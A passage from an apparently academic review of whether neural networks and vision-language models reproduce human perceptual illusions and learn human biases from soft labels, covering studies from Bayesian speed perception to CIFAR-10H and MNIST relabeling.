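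The model's numerical predictions were less accurate. It predicted that perceived speed would depend on the overall contrast of the two patterns, whereas people's judgments depended mostly on the ratio of their contrasts. Other researchers improved the fit by separately measuring how strong each contrast looked to each participant and using those values in the model. In *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception*, Stocker and Simoncelli (2005) also required that a refined version account for how a person's answers vary from trial to trial.

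Independent measurements leave less room for after-the-fact fitting. Zhang and colleagues set their model's remaining parameters using trials without a tilted surround. When they then added the precision measured from brain activity with the tilted surround, the model predicted the main features of the illusion. The added assumption about clockwise and counterclockwise judgments still leaves some room for such fitting.

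Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) compared their account of anchoring with data others had published. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) then tested its predictions in two new experiments that varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher, whether or not they had chosen the anchor themselves. This supports the idea that people respond to these penalties, but it doesn't show that they strike the best possible balance between time and accuracy. In research on planning that Lieder and Griffiths review, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of decisions and the time they took. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

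### Competence without the bias

Even if these accounts are right, they do not show that every competent system must have human biases. With the human eye's noise in the example, reporting the raw measurement would remove the bias but raise the average squared error from 2 to 4. The same trade-off applies to a machine with equally noisy measurements. But a machine with a measurement variance of 0.01 could report its raw measurements with almost no increase in error.

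The best estimate also depends on the environment. Suppose a camera watches a road where speeds are centered on 10, again with a variance of 4. The best estimate is then a weighted average of the measured speed and 10, so even a camera as noisy as the human eye should report a measured speed of 10 as 10. With the human prior, it would report 5. Similarly, anchoring is worth tolerating only if additional steps take a lot of time or computation, and a simple rule may lose its advantage when data are plentiful.

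A machine trained on human answers can therefore learn to correct for human limits that it does not have. Suppose people have a measurement variance of 4, the machine has one of 0.01, and the human prior is correct. People's answers are on average half the true speed, so the machine learns to halve its accurate readings. Its average squared error is then about 1. This is lower than a single person's error of 2, because training averages out the noise in individual answers, but about a hundred times the 0.01 the machine would get by reporting its readings unchanged.

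Copying people's answers can introduce errors even if the machine is exactly as noisy as people. If the only noise is fog that distorts the picture both receive, the machine learns to output 5 for a reading of 10, which is correct. But if the noise arises separately in the eye and in the camera, objects that give a camera reading of 10 have an average speed of 5, and people report their speed as 2.5 on average. A machine trained to match people's answers will output 2.5, because it corrects for its own noise and also copies people's correction for theirs.

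Training a network on true speeds instead of human judgments keeps it from inheriting the human bias. By minimizing its squared error, the network learns to shrink its readings by the amount that suits its own noise and environment. If the resulting bias resembles a human illusion, it arose independently and makes the network's estimates more accurate. This training requires a source of correct answers, such as a radar gun, and no instrument can measure which of three objects is least like the other two.

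## Which visual illusions networks share with people

If some illusions are by-products of good inference, networks trained on correct answers should develop them too, at least when their tasks and inputs resemble ours. Researchers have tested this on networks trained to clean up photographs, predict video or name objects. The training targets contained no information about how bright, long or fast anything looks to people, so any illusion these networks share with us would be a case of convergence.

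### Brightness and color

A gray square looks darker on a white background than on a black one. Vision scientists call this a contrast effect, because the square's apparent shade shifts away from its surroundings. Other patterns produce assimilation, in which the shade shifts toward the surroundings.

Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, looked for both effects in three small networks. One removed random noise from photographs, one removed blur, and one corrected for the color of the lighting, much as human vision does when white paper still looks white under a yellow lamp. Each network had one hidden layer, and its input and output were both images of 128 × 128 pixels. Training minimized the squared difference between the output and the clean or correctly lit photograph.

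These networks output images, so the researchers could measure illusions directly. They gave a network a picture with two areas of the same gray value and compared their values in the output. If the network made one area lighter and people also see that area as lighter, the network errs in the same direction as people. The table gives the results for five classic grayscale illusions.

| Illusion | What people misjudge | Noise removal | Lighting correction | Blur removal |
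|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon | Squares within a larger pattern | Human direction | Opposite | Opposite |
| Hong–Shevell | A ring among other rings | Human direction | Human direction | Human direction |
| White | Short gray bars on stripes | Human direction | Human direction | Human direction |
| Luminance gradient | Circles on a background that gradually gets lighter | Human direction | Human direction | Human direction |
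| Chevreul | Uniform bands that seem to change shade near their edges | No match | No match | Human direction |

The matches depended on small details. The Dungeon effect in the noise-removal network disappeared when the squares were 8 or more pixels wide instead of 4. It also weakened for the smallest squares, whereas finer patterns usually strengthen such effects in people. The researchers then enlarged the network's filters so that more neighboring pixels influenced each output. With the largest filters, narrowing the squares from 4 pixels to 3 changed the effect from assimilation to contrast.

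In *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks that had two or four hidden layers. These networks shifted brightness or color in the same direction as human perception in about 80% of cases. Matching the direction is a weak test, because a network that shifted every value at random would do so about half the time.

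Their second experiment was stricter. In an older study of color perception, people had looked at a colored patch on a colored surround and chosen a color that looked the same on a neutral background. For each network, the researchers searched for the color *t*′ that produced the same response on the neutral background *w* as the original color *t* produced on the surround *s*:

$$t' = \arg\min_{t^*} \lVert r(t^*, w) - r(t, s) \rVert$$

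Here *r* is the network's output at the location of the patch. This puts the network's illusion in the same units as the human one. In the networks with four hidden layers, the illusions were about as large as people's but in the opposite direction. A patch on a red surround looks less red to people, but the networks responded as if it were more red.

The researchers found that multiplication by a single matrix could reproduce about 95% of these networks' responses, and that the matrix mostly computed weighted averages of nearby pixels. Suppose a network gives each pixel 80% of its own value plus 20% of the average value around it. A patch with a value of 0.5 then becomes 0.58 on a surround of 0.9 and 0.42 on a surround of 0.1. Averaging reduces noise because neighboring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same surface and their random errors partly cancel. But it also shifts a simple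 patch on a plain surround toward the surround's value (assimilation), whereas people see the patch as more different from its surround (contrast).

The matrix also showed a closer resemblance to human vision. The networks had learned to separate colors along three directions: dark to light, pink to green, and yellow-orange to blue. These are similar to the channels vision scientists have identified in people. The networks also filtered brightness and color at different levels of detail, as people do. Training on two sets of calibrated, unedited images produced similar filters, which suggests that the filters didn't depend on human preferences introduced by any editing of online photographs.

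The illusions nearly vanished in a network that was much better at removing noise. Gomez-Villa and colleagues tested a 17-layer network that recovered all but 2% of the clean signal, while the simpler networks missed 10 or 11%. Its shifts did not match the human direction in three of the five gray illusions and were tiny in the other two. The test pictures contain no noise, so a good noise remover should leave them unchanged. This result shows that removing noise well does not require these illusions, though one network cannot show that better networks generally have weaker illusions.

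### Illusory motion

Rotating Snakes is a still picture of colored rings that most people see turning. Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, tested it on PredNet, a network that predicts the next frame of a video. Each of its four layers predicts its own input and passes only the error to the layer above. This design follows predictive coding, the theory that the brain continually predicts sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. PredNet was trained to predict the actual next frame in about 530,000 frames (five hours) of video from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps.

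The researchers first gave the trained network film of a turning propeller, and it predicted frames in which the propeller kept turning the right way. They then gave it the same still picture of one ring 20 times in a row and had it predict the next frames, which should have been identical to the picture. They measured motion between successive predicted frames using optical flow, a standard method for tracking how each part of an image shifts. The ring turned slightly in the direction that people see. Control pictures with the same shapes and colors, in which people see no motion, did not turn. In a version with four rings, the average shift was 0.081 pixels for the illusion and 0.013 for the control.

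The network's predictions only partly matched what people see. People do not see a ring turn while they are looking straight at it, and the speed of the other rings seems to vary from moment to moment. In the network's predictions, all four rings turned at once. Human vision is sharp at the center and blurry at the edges. PredNet has no such difference, and Watanabe and colleagues say a better model would need one.

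PredNet predicted the propeller's real rotation after about 40,000 training frames, but it predicted the ring's illusory rotation only after about 400,000. Further training therefore brought out an illusion in PredNet, whereas the most capable noise-removal network had the weakest illusions of its group.

Later work raised doubts about how reliably video prediction leads to this illusion. Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022), in *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, tested such networks on 1,500 pictures. The networks clearly separated a group of illusions from the other pictures, but they sometimes predicted motion in ordinary pictures that look still to people. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, reproduced the original result and then examined ten PredNets of identical design. These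 varied widely in whether they showed the illusion, so learning to predict video does not guarantee it. Chance differences in training apparently matter as well, as they can in determining which of several rules a classifier learns.

A bug also made the original training video play the same two frames in a row, according to *Sample Weight Models for Predictive Coding Deep Neural Network*, a note that accompanies the published networks. The motion was therefore less natural than the researchers had intended, and the note provides a network trained on a corrected version.

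Another motion illusion has a clearer negative result. In the double-drift illusion, a blurry striped patch moves across a screen while its stripes drift at a right angle to its path. People who see the patch from the corner of their eye combine the two motions. If the patch moves straight up while its stripes drift to the right, it seems to travel diagonally. One explanation is that position is hard to judge at the edge of vision, so it makes sense for the visual system to use the stripes' motion when estimating where the patch is.

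Maechler and Soni (2025), in *Video DNNs do not see motion illusions*, showed such patches to networks that process video. Some clips had the same physical path but looked different to people, and others had different paths but looked the same. A layer that encoded the perceived path should have similar representations of the clips that look the same, but every layer grouped the clips by physical path. In human brains, early visual areas also encode the physical path, and the illusory path emerges only at later stages. The networks' representations resembled those of the early areas.

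Maechler and Soni report this for all the networks they tested, but they show detailed results for only one, a transformer trained to recognize human actions in short clips. Blurring each frame more heavily away from a simulated point of gaze, to imitate the loss of detail at the edge of human vision, made no difference. But the network had already been trained on sharp video. That training never required it to locate things from unreliable evidence, so it had no pressure to learn the strategy that may cause the human illusion. Training a network on blurred video from the start would be a fairer test of convergence.

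### The scintillating grid

Networks that name objects do not output an image, so researchers have to look for illusions in their representations. *ImageNet-trained deep neural networks exhibit illusion-like response to the Scintillating grid* (Sun and Dekel, 2021) did this using a pattern of gray bars on a black background, with a white disk wherever two bars cross. Black smudges seem to flash inside the disks as people's eyes move over the grid.

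The researchers used two standard image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-101. They made 21 versions of each grid, in which the disks went from white to black in equal steps, and measured how far the network's representation of each version was from that of the original. Judging by the pixels alone, the distance should keep growing as the disks get darker. But if white disks in the grid partly register as black, the original should be closer to the version with black disks than to some of the versions with gray ones. The distance would then rise and fall again. Let *R*(μ) be the distance when the disks have brightness μ, where 1 is white and 0 is black. The size of the fall is

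$$d(\mu) = \max_{\mu' \ge \mu} R(\mu') - R(\mu)$$

If the distance climbs to 1.3 for gray disks and drops to 1.1 for black ones, for example, then *d*(0) = 0.2.

In VGG-19, the distance averaged across 375 grids with different numbers, sizes and positions of disks peaked at a brightness of 0.45 and then fell. ResNet-101 gave similar results. The fall was smaller when the researchers made the bars wavy or the disks larger, changes that weaken the illusion in people. On average, there was no fall when they removed the bars, moved the disks away from the crossings or darkened parts of ordinary photographs. The effect built up in the middle layers of both networks.

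Sun and Dekel concluded that an illusion-like response explains the results better than a simpler possibility, that disks close to the bars' brightness of 0.5 blend into them. An image without visible disks might be far from the original for that reason alone, and the distance would shrink again once black disks became visible. Sun and Dekel kept a thin light border around each disk to preserve its shape, and they also varied the borders and the background. The grids with wavy bars support their conclusion, because gray disks blend into wavy bars just as easily, yet the fall was smaller.

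The comparison with people is less secure. The only human ratings came from the two researchers, who scored the strength of the illusion in a few images. Their scores reached half their maximum at a brightness of 0.45, compared with 0.3 for VGG-19 and 0.2 for ResNet-101, so the human illusion covered a wider range. The networks also showed a fall for some images that people see correctly. The human illusion depends on eye movements, while the networks received a single still image. The networks may encode white and black disks as similar, but nothing in them corresponds to the smudge that people see appear and disappear.

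A network's explicit answers are easier to interpret than distances between representations. In *Brain-like illusion produced by Skye’s Oblique Grating in deep neural networks*, Zhang, Yoshida and Li (2024) trained networks to tell horizontal bars from tilted ones, using pictures without any illusion. They then tested the networks on horizontal bars in patterns that make them look tilted to people, and the networks made human-like errors. The researchers had also measured how strongly each pattern misled people, but they used these measurements only for comparison, not for training. The networks therefore acquired an illusion even though they had learned from correct answers, as convergence predicts.

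### Do more human-like networks show stronger illusions?

Sun and Dekel chose their two classifiers partly because both did well on Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks that ranks vision networks by how closely they match brain activity and behavior. In July 2021, VGG-19 was seventh and ResNet-101 ninth out of 148 networks. If illusions are a sign of human-like vision, other networks with high scores should have them too.

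Kraus, Verkerk and Keemink (2025), in *Comparing Brain-Score and ImageNet performance with responses to the scintillating grid illusion*, checked this in 51 networks. They used the same images but a slightly different measure, which adds up the fall in distance over all the disk shades after the peak and subtracts the corresponding total for control images. A network therefore scores highly only if it responds specifically to the illusion. Forty-one networks had a statistically significant response.

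How strongly a network showed the illusion had little to do with how brain-like or accurate it was. Illusion strength had a correlation of −0.15 with Brain-Score, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation, and −0.06 with ImageNet accuracy. These estimates are imprecise because the sample had only 51 networks. If we treat the networks as independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with Brain-Score runs from about −0.41 to 0.13, so a moderate negative relationship is possible but a strong positive one is very unlikely. No network in the sample had both a high Brain-Score and a strong illusion.

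Architecture mattered more. Most of the networks with strong responses were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. In transformers, every part of an image can influence every other part from the start, and 7 of the 10 transformers without convolutions had no strong response. The networks with a response also differed in how they represented the intermediate shades. VGG-19 grouped lighter and darker disks roughly as the human illusion would predict, but many others did not, so the networks may have passed the test for different reasons.

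Some networks may have passed the test because gray disks blend into gray bars. The control images that Kraus and colleagues describe either have no bars or have disks between the bars, so the disks never blend into them. The grids with wavy bars would check this explanation better, but they are not among the controls described. The 41 is therefore best read as the number of networks with an illusion-like response, and some of those responses may be unrelated to the human illusion.

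Kraus and colleagues take the lack of correlation as a hint that Brain-Score fails to measure something important about the brain. It could also mean that this illusion depends on a few details of processing that have little influence on overall similarity. Some illusions do seem to depend on particular components. People see a bright square between four disks when each disk has a suitable notch cut out, but ordinary networks, in which information flows only from input to output, do not register the square as people do. *Predictive Coding Feedback Results in Perceived Illusory Contours* reports that adding feedback connections, which the visual cortex also has, led a network to respond to illusory contours like the edges of this square. This made the network more like the brain in one respect, without using any human judgments.

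This is only indirect evidence about human-aligned models. The networks also differ in size, design and training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of teaching one network to match human similarity judgments. A direct test would measure the response to the scintillating grid in one of the AligNet students before and after alignment, and in the control trained without human answers. The result is hard to predict, because the THINGS participants did not judge the brightness of disks, and a student that relies less on color and texture after alignment might even respond more weakly to the grid.

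### Vision-language models and famous figures

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles are the same size, but one has large circles around it and the other has small ones. People see the circle with small ones around it as larger. A vision-language model that has learned about the illusion from text can answer that the two are the same size without comparing them.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested this by altering the pictures. They generated hundreds of images from 27 classic illusions of size, brightness and orientation. For each one they made versions in which the two things being compared really did differ, by ten different amounts. They also made controls without the misleading parts, such as the two Ebbinghaus circles on their own. They asked 15 models each question in two opposite forms, such as whether two lines are the same length and whether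 they differ in length, and counted an answer as correct only if both replies were right.

A model that always replies that the two things are equal scores 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered versions. Someone who falls for every illusion but notices every real difference gets the opposite scores. Both average 50%, so the average alone doesn't show how a model answers. The table shows the results for five of the models.

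| Model | Original illusions | Altered illusions | Original controls | Altered controls | Illusion multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52% | 20.90% | 92.07% | 50.17% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |

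GPT-5 almost always answers that the two things being compared are equal. This is physically correct for the famous figures, so GPT-5 does not share the human illusions there, but it gives the same answer when the difference is real. This fits the earlier finding in *The Illusion-Illusion* that models call harmless look-alikes illusions. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have the same average on the illusions, 48.09%, although their patterns of answers are completely different.

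GPT-5 noticed the real difference in only about half the altered controls, which lack the misleading parts, so some of its failures have nothing to do with memory. Sun and colleagues therefore calculate an illusion multiplier, which divides the change in accuracy between original and altered illusions by the corresponding change for the controls. GPT-5's accuracy dropped by 87.27 points on the illusions and 44.31 points on the controls, which gives a multiplier of 1.97. They take a value above 1 as a sign that memory overrides vision, a value near 1 as a sign that the two compete, and a value well below 1 as a sign of weak vision.

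The multiplier can mislead when a model does badly on the original illusions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B got only 22% of them right, so its accuracy could fall by at most 22 points, whereas on the controls it fell by 64. This limit partly explains its low multiplier. The multiplier also counts gains and losses the same way, so Claude Haiku 4.5's five-point gain on the altered illusions over the originals has the same effect as a five-point loss.

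In two of the model families, the more capable models seemed to rely more on memory. The multiplier was 0.12 for GPT-5 Nano, 1.24 for GPT-5 Mini and 1.97 for GPT-5, and it was higher for Claude Opus 4.1 than for Claude Haiku 4.5. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle altered figures better.

Two further experiments tried to make the models look more carefully at size illusions. Drawing guide lines or grids over the pictures raised accuracy on the originals for 13 of the 15 models but lowered it on the altered versions for 12. Sun and colleagues suggest that the lines made the famous figures easier to recognize, so the models relied more on recall.

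They also instructed the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. GPT-5's accuracy then rose by 64 percentage points on the altered pictures but fell by 84 on the originals. It now usually called equal things different, as people do when they fall for an illusion. It might have human-like illusions once it stops relying on memory, but a model that had merely switched its standard reply from "same" to "different" would produce a similar pattern. Asking which of the two circles is larger would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that shares the illusion should consistently choose the one surrounded by small circles.

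## Training classifiers on human label distributions

The networks that showed illusions after training on photographs or video cannot have learned them from people, but a classifier trained on many people's labels for each image could learn their mistakes. Researchers have trained such classifiers mainly because they expected people's disagreements to be informative.

### Soft labels and cross-entropy

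Suppose 50 people are shown a blurred photograph of a dog, and 35 call it a cat while 15 call it a dog. An ordinary label gives only one category, but a soft label can give both, as 70% cat and 30% dog. A classifier's soft labels cover the possible categories of a single image, whereas AligNet's covered the pairs in a triplet.

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy,

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_c p_c \ln q_c$$

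where *p*ᶜ is the target probability of category *c* and *q*ᶜ is the network's probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A network that copies the 70/30 split has a loss of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.61 nats. A network that gives "dog" a probability of 90% has a loss of −0.7 ln 0.1 − 0.3 ln 0.9, or 1.64 nats. The second network has the better answer, but training would move it toward the human confusion. No answer has a lower loss than an exact copy of the split.

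If the target were the correct label, "dog", the copy would have a loss of 1.20 nats and the better answer 0.11. If the target were people's majority label, training would push the network toward complete confidence in "cat". So a soft label can be a worse target than the correct label but a better one than the majority label.

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) argue for soft labels because a classifier should estimate the probability of each category given the image. If 70% of photographs that look like a given image show cats, the right probability for "cat" is 70%, even if that image shows a dog. People's votes are a good target to the extent that they match these frequencies. Peterson and colleagues expect votes to match them better than single labels do, but they do not measure this directly.

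### CIFAR-10H

Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 human judgments of 10,000 images, about 51 per image. The images come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten categories, such as cat, dog, ship and truck. Peterson and colleagues chose it partly because people disagree more about such small pictures. Each of 2,571 participants sorted 200 images as quickly and accurately as they could. About 30% of the images accounted for most of the disagreement.

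In one experiment, the researchers trained eight types of network from scratch, once on the original labels and once on people's votes. Training on the votes raised average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images from 83.5 to 84.5%. Accuracy rose from 49.4 to 51.4% on ImageNet-Far, a set of less similar images that counts ibexes as deer and zebras as horses. An ibex is a wild goat, so the test partly rewards stretching a category in a plausible way.

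In another experiment, they started with networks already trained on the 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images. They fine-tuned these networks on 9,000 of the images people had judged and tested them on the remaining 1,000, repeating this for ten splits. They also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of 2,000 images in the same categories. The table gives the cross-entropy for three of the networks, where lower is better. "Category averages" means that every image of a dog, for example, had the same soft label, the average of people's votes for all dog images.

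| Network | Labels for fine-tuning | Loss on people's votes | Loss on original labels | Loss on CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | Original | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| VGG | Votes for each image | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| VGG | Category averages | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| DenseNet | Original | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet | Votes for each image | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| DenseNet | Category averages | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
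| PyramidNet | Original | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| PyramidNet | Votes for each image | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| PyramidNet | Category averages | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

Training on people's votes made the networks predict those votes much better. It also lowered the loss on CIFAR-10.1, but slightly raised it on the original labels of the held-out images. Peterson and colleagues report no loss of accuracy, so the networks mostly became less confident. Lower confidence reduces the loss where errors are common, because cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident errors. A network that gives the correct category a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 nats, compared with 2.3 if it gives 10%. The slightly higher loss on the original labels could come from this lower confidence, from copying people's mistakes, or from both.

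On CIFAR-10.1, the category averages worked about as well as the votes for each image, and for PyramidNet they worked better. Most of the gain on new images therefore does not seem to depend on learning which particular dogs people mistake for cats.

Peterson and colleagues use the loss on people's votes to measure how "reasonable" a network's errors are. They reason that mistaking a dog for a cat is better than mistaking it for a truck. But using this measure means treating people's votes as the right standard, so a network that gives the blurred dog a 90% probability of being a dog counts as less reasonable than one that copies the 70/30 split. The measure makes more sense when the goal is to predict people, as in the researchers' example of a driverless car that has to anticipate what nearby drivers will do.

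They also tested the networks with adversarial attacks, small changes to an image chosen to mislead a classifier. After a simple attack, the networks fine-tuned on votes were more accurate than the controls in five of eight cases, less accurate in two and equal in one. The largest gain was from 17% to 29%. The networks fine-tuned on votes were also less confident in their errors under attack, and their loss was roughly half that of the controls. A stronger attack, which adjusts the image repeatedly, reduced accuracy to 1% with the votes and 0% without them.

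### Why people disagree

A 70/30 split between two labels can arise because the image is ambiguous, because people define the category differently, because some of them are careless, or because most of them make the same mistake. Hechinger, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop*, show that even trained experts often disagree when they sort satellite images by local climate zone, since both the images and the zones are ambiguous. In a language task, 100 people read that an elderly woman "crafts a design on a loom" and judged whether this implies that she is sewing. Thirty-five thought it did, 34 thought it implied she was not, and 31 thought it did neither. They probably agreed about what the woman was doing but not about what counts as sewing.

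A network should learn the uncertainty that comes from an ambiguous image, provided the votes match how often such images show each category. Whether it should also learn people's disagreement about what a category means depends on its purpose. A network used to interpret ordinary speech should represent how people use the word "sewing", while one used to catalog a museum's textiles should follow the curator's definition.

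Careless annotators only add noise to the labels. If 5% of people click at random on one of ten labels, a clear picture of a dog gets 95.5% of its votes for "dog" and 0.5% for each other label, which makes the network a little too cautious. Mistakes that many annotators share are more harmful, and a network meant to name what is in a picture should not learn them.

A shared mistake and an ambiguous image can produce the same votes. Two photographs of dogs could each get 35 votes for "cat" and 15 for "dog". One might be so blurred that 70% of similar photographs do show cats, while the other might be a sharp picture of a cat-like breed that most people don't recognize. Their soft labels would be identical, and asking more people would not show which photograph is ambiguous.

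Asking people how sure they are can help explain some of the disagreement in their labels. If most say they are unsure, the image is probably ambiguous. If they are all sure but give different answers, they may be using different definitions, or some may be careless. But people can also be sure of a shared mistake, and detecting one requires evidence other than their answers, such as a sharper copy of the photograph.

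### Corrected labels and soft labels

Collecting many votes can also correct wrong labels. Such corrections may explain some of the gains in the CIFAR-10H experiments, since the control networks were trained on the original labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the effect of correcting labels from the effect of training on human uncertainty. They asked 480 people to judge images of digits, with about six people per image. Participants answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. In one version of the soft labels, "unsure" counted half as much as "yes".

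Some of the images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose labels come from the writing process. Others came from Ambiguous-MNIST, for which a generative network blended pairs of digits and a classifier labeled the results. People's most frequent answer differed from the original label for about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the Ambiguous-MNIST images.

The researchers trained three small networks on the original labels, on people's majority labels and on soft labels. Comparing original with majority labels shows the effect of relabeling, and comparing majority with soft labels shows the effect of keeping the disagreement. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for LeNet, a convolutional network. An answer counts as correct if it matches people's most frequent answer.

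| Test images | Effect of relabeling | Effect of soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, people agreed | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| MNIST, people disagreed | −0.2 | +2.9 |
| Artificial digits, people agreed | +14.8 | +4.0 |
| Artificial digits, people disagreed | +4.4 | +4.4 |

The soft labels therefore had a benefit of their own, but for artificial digits that people agreed on, correcting the labels mattered much more.

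Soft labels also made the networks' uncertainty more like people's. On MNIST digits that people disagreed about, LeNet's divergence from their votes was 2.21 after training on the original labels, 1.66 on majority labels and 0.67 on soft labels. Pavlovic and colleagues call this better calibration, but calibration usually means that a network's confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A network that copies an overconfident human mistake would score well on their measure but be badly calibrated in the usual sense.

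The classifier's labels were a poor substitute for people's judgments. In the network with two hidden layers, confidence correlated with the share of people who were unsure at −0.72 after training on human soft labels, but at only −0.10 after training on the classifier's. These experiments used simple digits and deliberately small networks, and Pavlovic and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for natural photographs.

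### Human-like uncertainty without human votes

Networks can also have trouble with the same images as people without learning from their votes. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used CIFAR-10H to examine the errors of classifiers trained on ordinary labels. They define the label uncertainty of an image as

$$u = 1 - p_c + \max_{y \neq c} p_y$$

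where *p*ᶜ is the share of people who chose the original label *c*, and the last term is the share who chose the most popular alternative. For the blurred dog, *u* is 1 − 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.4. The average over all the test images was below 0.1. For the images that leading attack-resistant networks got wrong, it was between 0.17 and 0.23.

The networks thus made more errors where people disagreed, but human confusion accounts for only some of them. If *u* is 1 or more, some other label was at least as popular as the original one. Since *u* is never negative and averaged 0.23 over the misclassified images, it can reach 1 for at most 23% of them. For at least 77% of the errors, then, people chose the original label more often than any other.

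Learning what images usually look like can also make a network's probabilities more like people's votes. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks both to sort images and to model which images are probable. Such a network computes a score for each category. A category's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all the scores' exponentials, and that sum indicates how probable the image is. If the only categories are dog and cat, with scores of 3 and 1, the probability of "dog" is 88% and the sum is 22.8. Scores of 1 and −1 also give 88%, but the sum is only 3.1, so the network assigns that image about one-seventh the probability.

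The researchers trained 11 networks of the same design, varying the weight α on modeling images from 0 (only classifying) to 1 (only modeling images). The network with α = 0.8 matched the CIFAR-10H votes best, although none of the networks had trained on those votes. This is convergence, since the ordinary labels recorded each image's category but not how people's answers were divided.

Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that people disagree most about unusual images, which a model of probable images can detect. They acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. They needed the human votes to find the best value of α, 0.8, and the best value for matching the parts of an image that people rely on was different, 0.3. So a designer could not set α to 0.8 and expect human-like vision in general. They warn that a more human-like network can reproduce human errors and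 overconfidence.

They treat 0.55 nats, the cross-entropy between separate groups of people, as the human ceiling, but it isn't a strict limit. The fine-tuned networks of Peterson and colleagues had already reached about 0.3. Agreement between people on the Levels dataset wasn't a strict limit either.

### Have networks copied the mistakes?

None of these studies isolates the images that most people get wrong to test whether training on votes makes a network repeat those errors. The MNIST results of Pavlovic and colleagues come closest, because MNIST's original labels do not depend on the majority vote. If someone was asked to write a 7 and most people read it as a 1, the original label is still 7.

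The table shows, for digits that people disagreed about, how often the networks matched people's judgments and how often they matched the original labels. The last column subtracts the second score from the first. This gives the share of images on which the network matched people's judgment but not the original label, minus the share on which it matched the label but not people's judgment.

| Network | Training labels | Matches original label | Matches people's majority | Difference |
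|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Original | 56.61% | 59.79% | 3.18 |
| One hidden layer | Human soft labels | 58.91% | 62.35% | 3.44 |
| Two hidden layers | Original | 57.94% | 60.32% | 2.38 |
| Two hidden layers | Human soft labels | 60.23% | 64.90% | 4.67 |
| LeNet | Original | 72.49% | 73.90% | 1.41 |
| LeNet | Human soft labels | 73.72% | 76.63% | 2.91 |

When people and the writers disagreed about a digit, even the networks trained on the original labels matched people's answers more often than the writers'. That makes sense if a badly written 7 looks like most 1s, because "1" is then a reasonable guess from the image alone. Training on human soft labels increased this difference by 0.3 to 2.3 points in all three networks, which is consistent with the networks learning some of people's misreadings.

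This is weak evidence of copying. Many of the scores vary by a point or two between training runs. People also judged that a few images were not digits, an answer that does not occur among the original labels, and this could account for part of the increase. The soft labels also raised agreement with the original labels by 1.2 to 2.3 points, so they helped overall even if the networks copied some misreadings.

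Majority labels did worse by this standard. They lowered agreement with the original labels from 72.49% to 69.84% for LeNet and from 57.94% to 56.35% for the network with two hidden layers, but raised it slightly for the network with one hidden layer. If 70% of people misread a digit and 30% read it correctly, a majority label assigns 100% to the wrong digit, while a soft label keeps 30% on the correct one.

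## Typicality, similarity and association errors in concept spaces

Unlike a classifier trained on people's votes for image names, a network trained on odd-one-out triplets learns only which images belong closer together. A later classifier has to find the categories in the resulting space, but human similarity judgments don't always follow category boundaries. People treat some members of a category as better examples than others, even when a strict rule defines the category, and they pair things that merely occur together, such as a dog and a bone.

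### Better and worse examples

Typicality is how good an example of its category people consider something to be. Most people would call a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. The psychologists Rosch and Mervis call the clearest cases of a category "prototypes", and the other members range from better to poorer examples. People rate typicality reliably, and for everyday categories these ratings need not involve any mistake. In *Natural categories*, 30 Princeton students decided which items belonged to which categories. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about items like bookends and often changed their answers in a second session. Answers about such borderline items can't be marked wrong, because the category has no exact boundary.

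Odd numbers have an exact definition. Yet Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) found in *What some concepts might not be* that people rate some odd numbers as better examples of the category than others. A textbook passage quoted by Vardosanidze (2019) calls this the "odd number paradox". The ratings are harmless as long as people still sort every number correctly.

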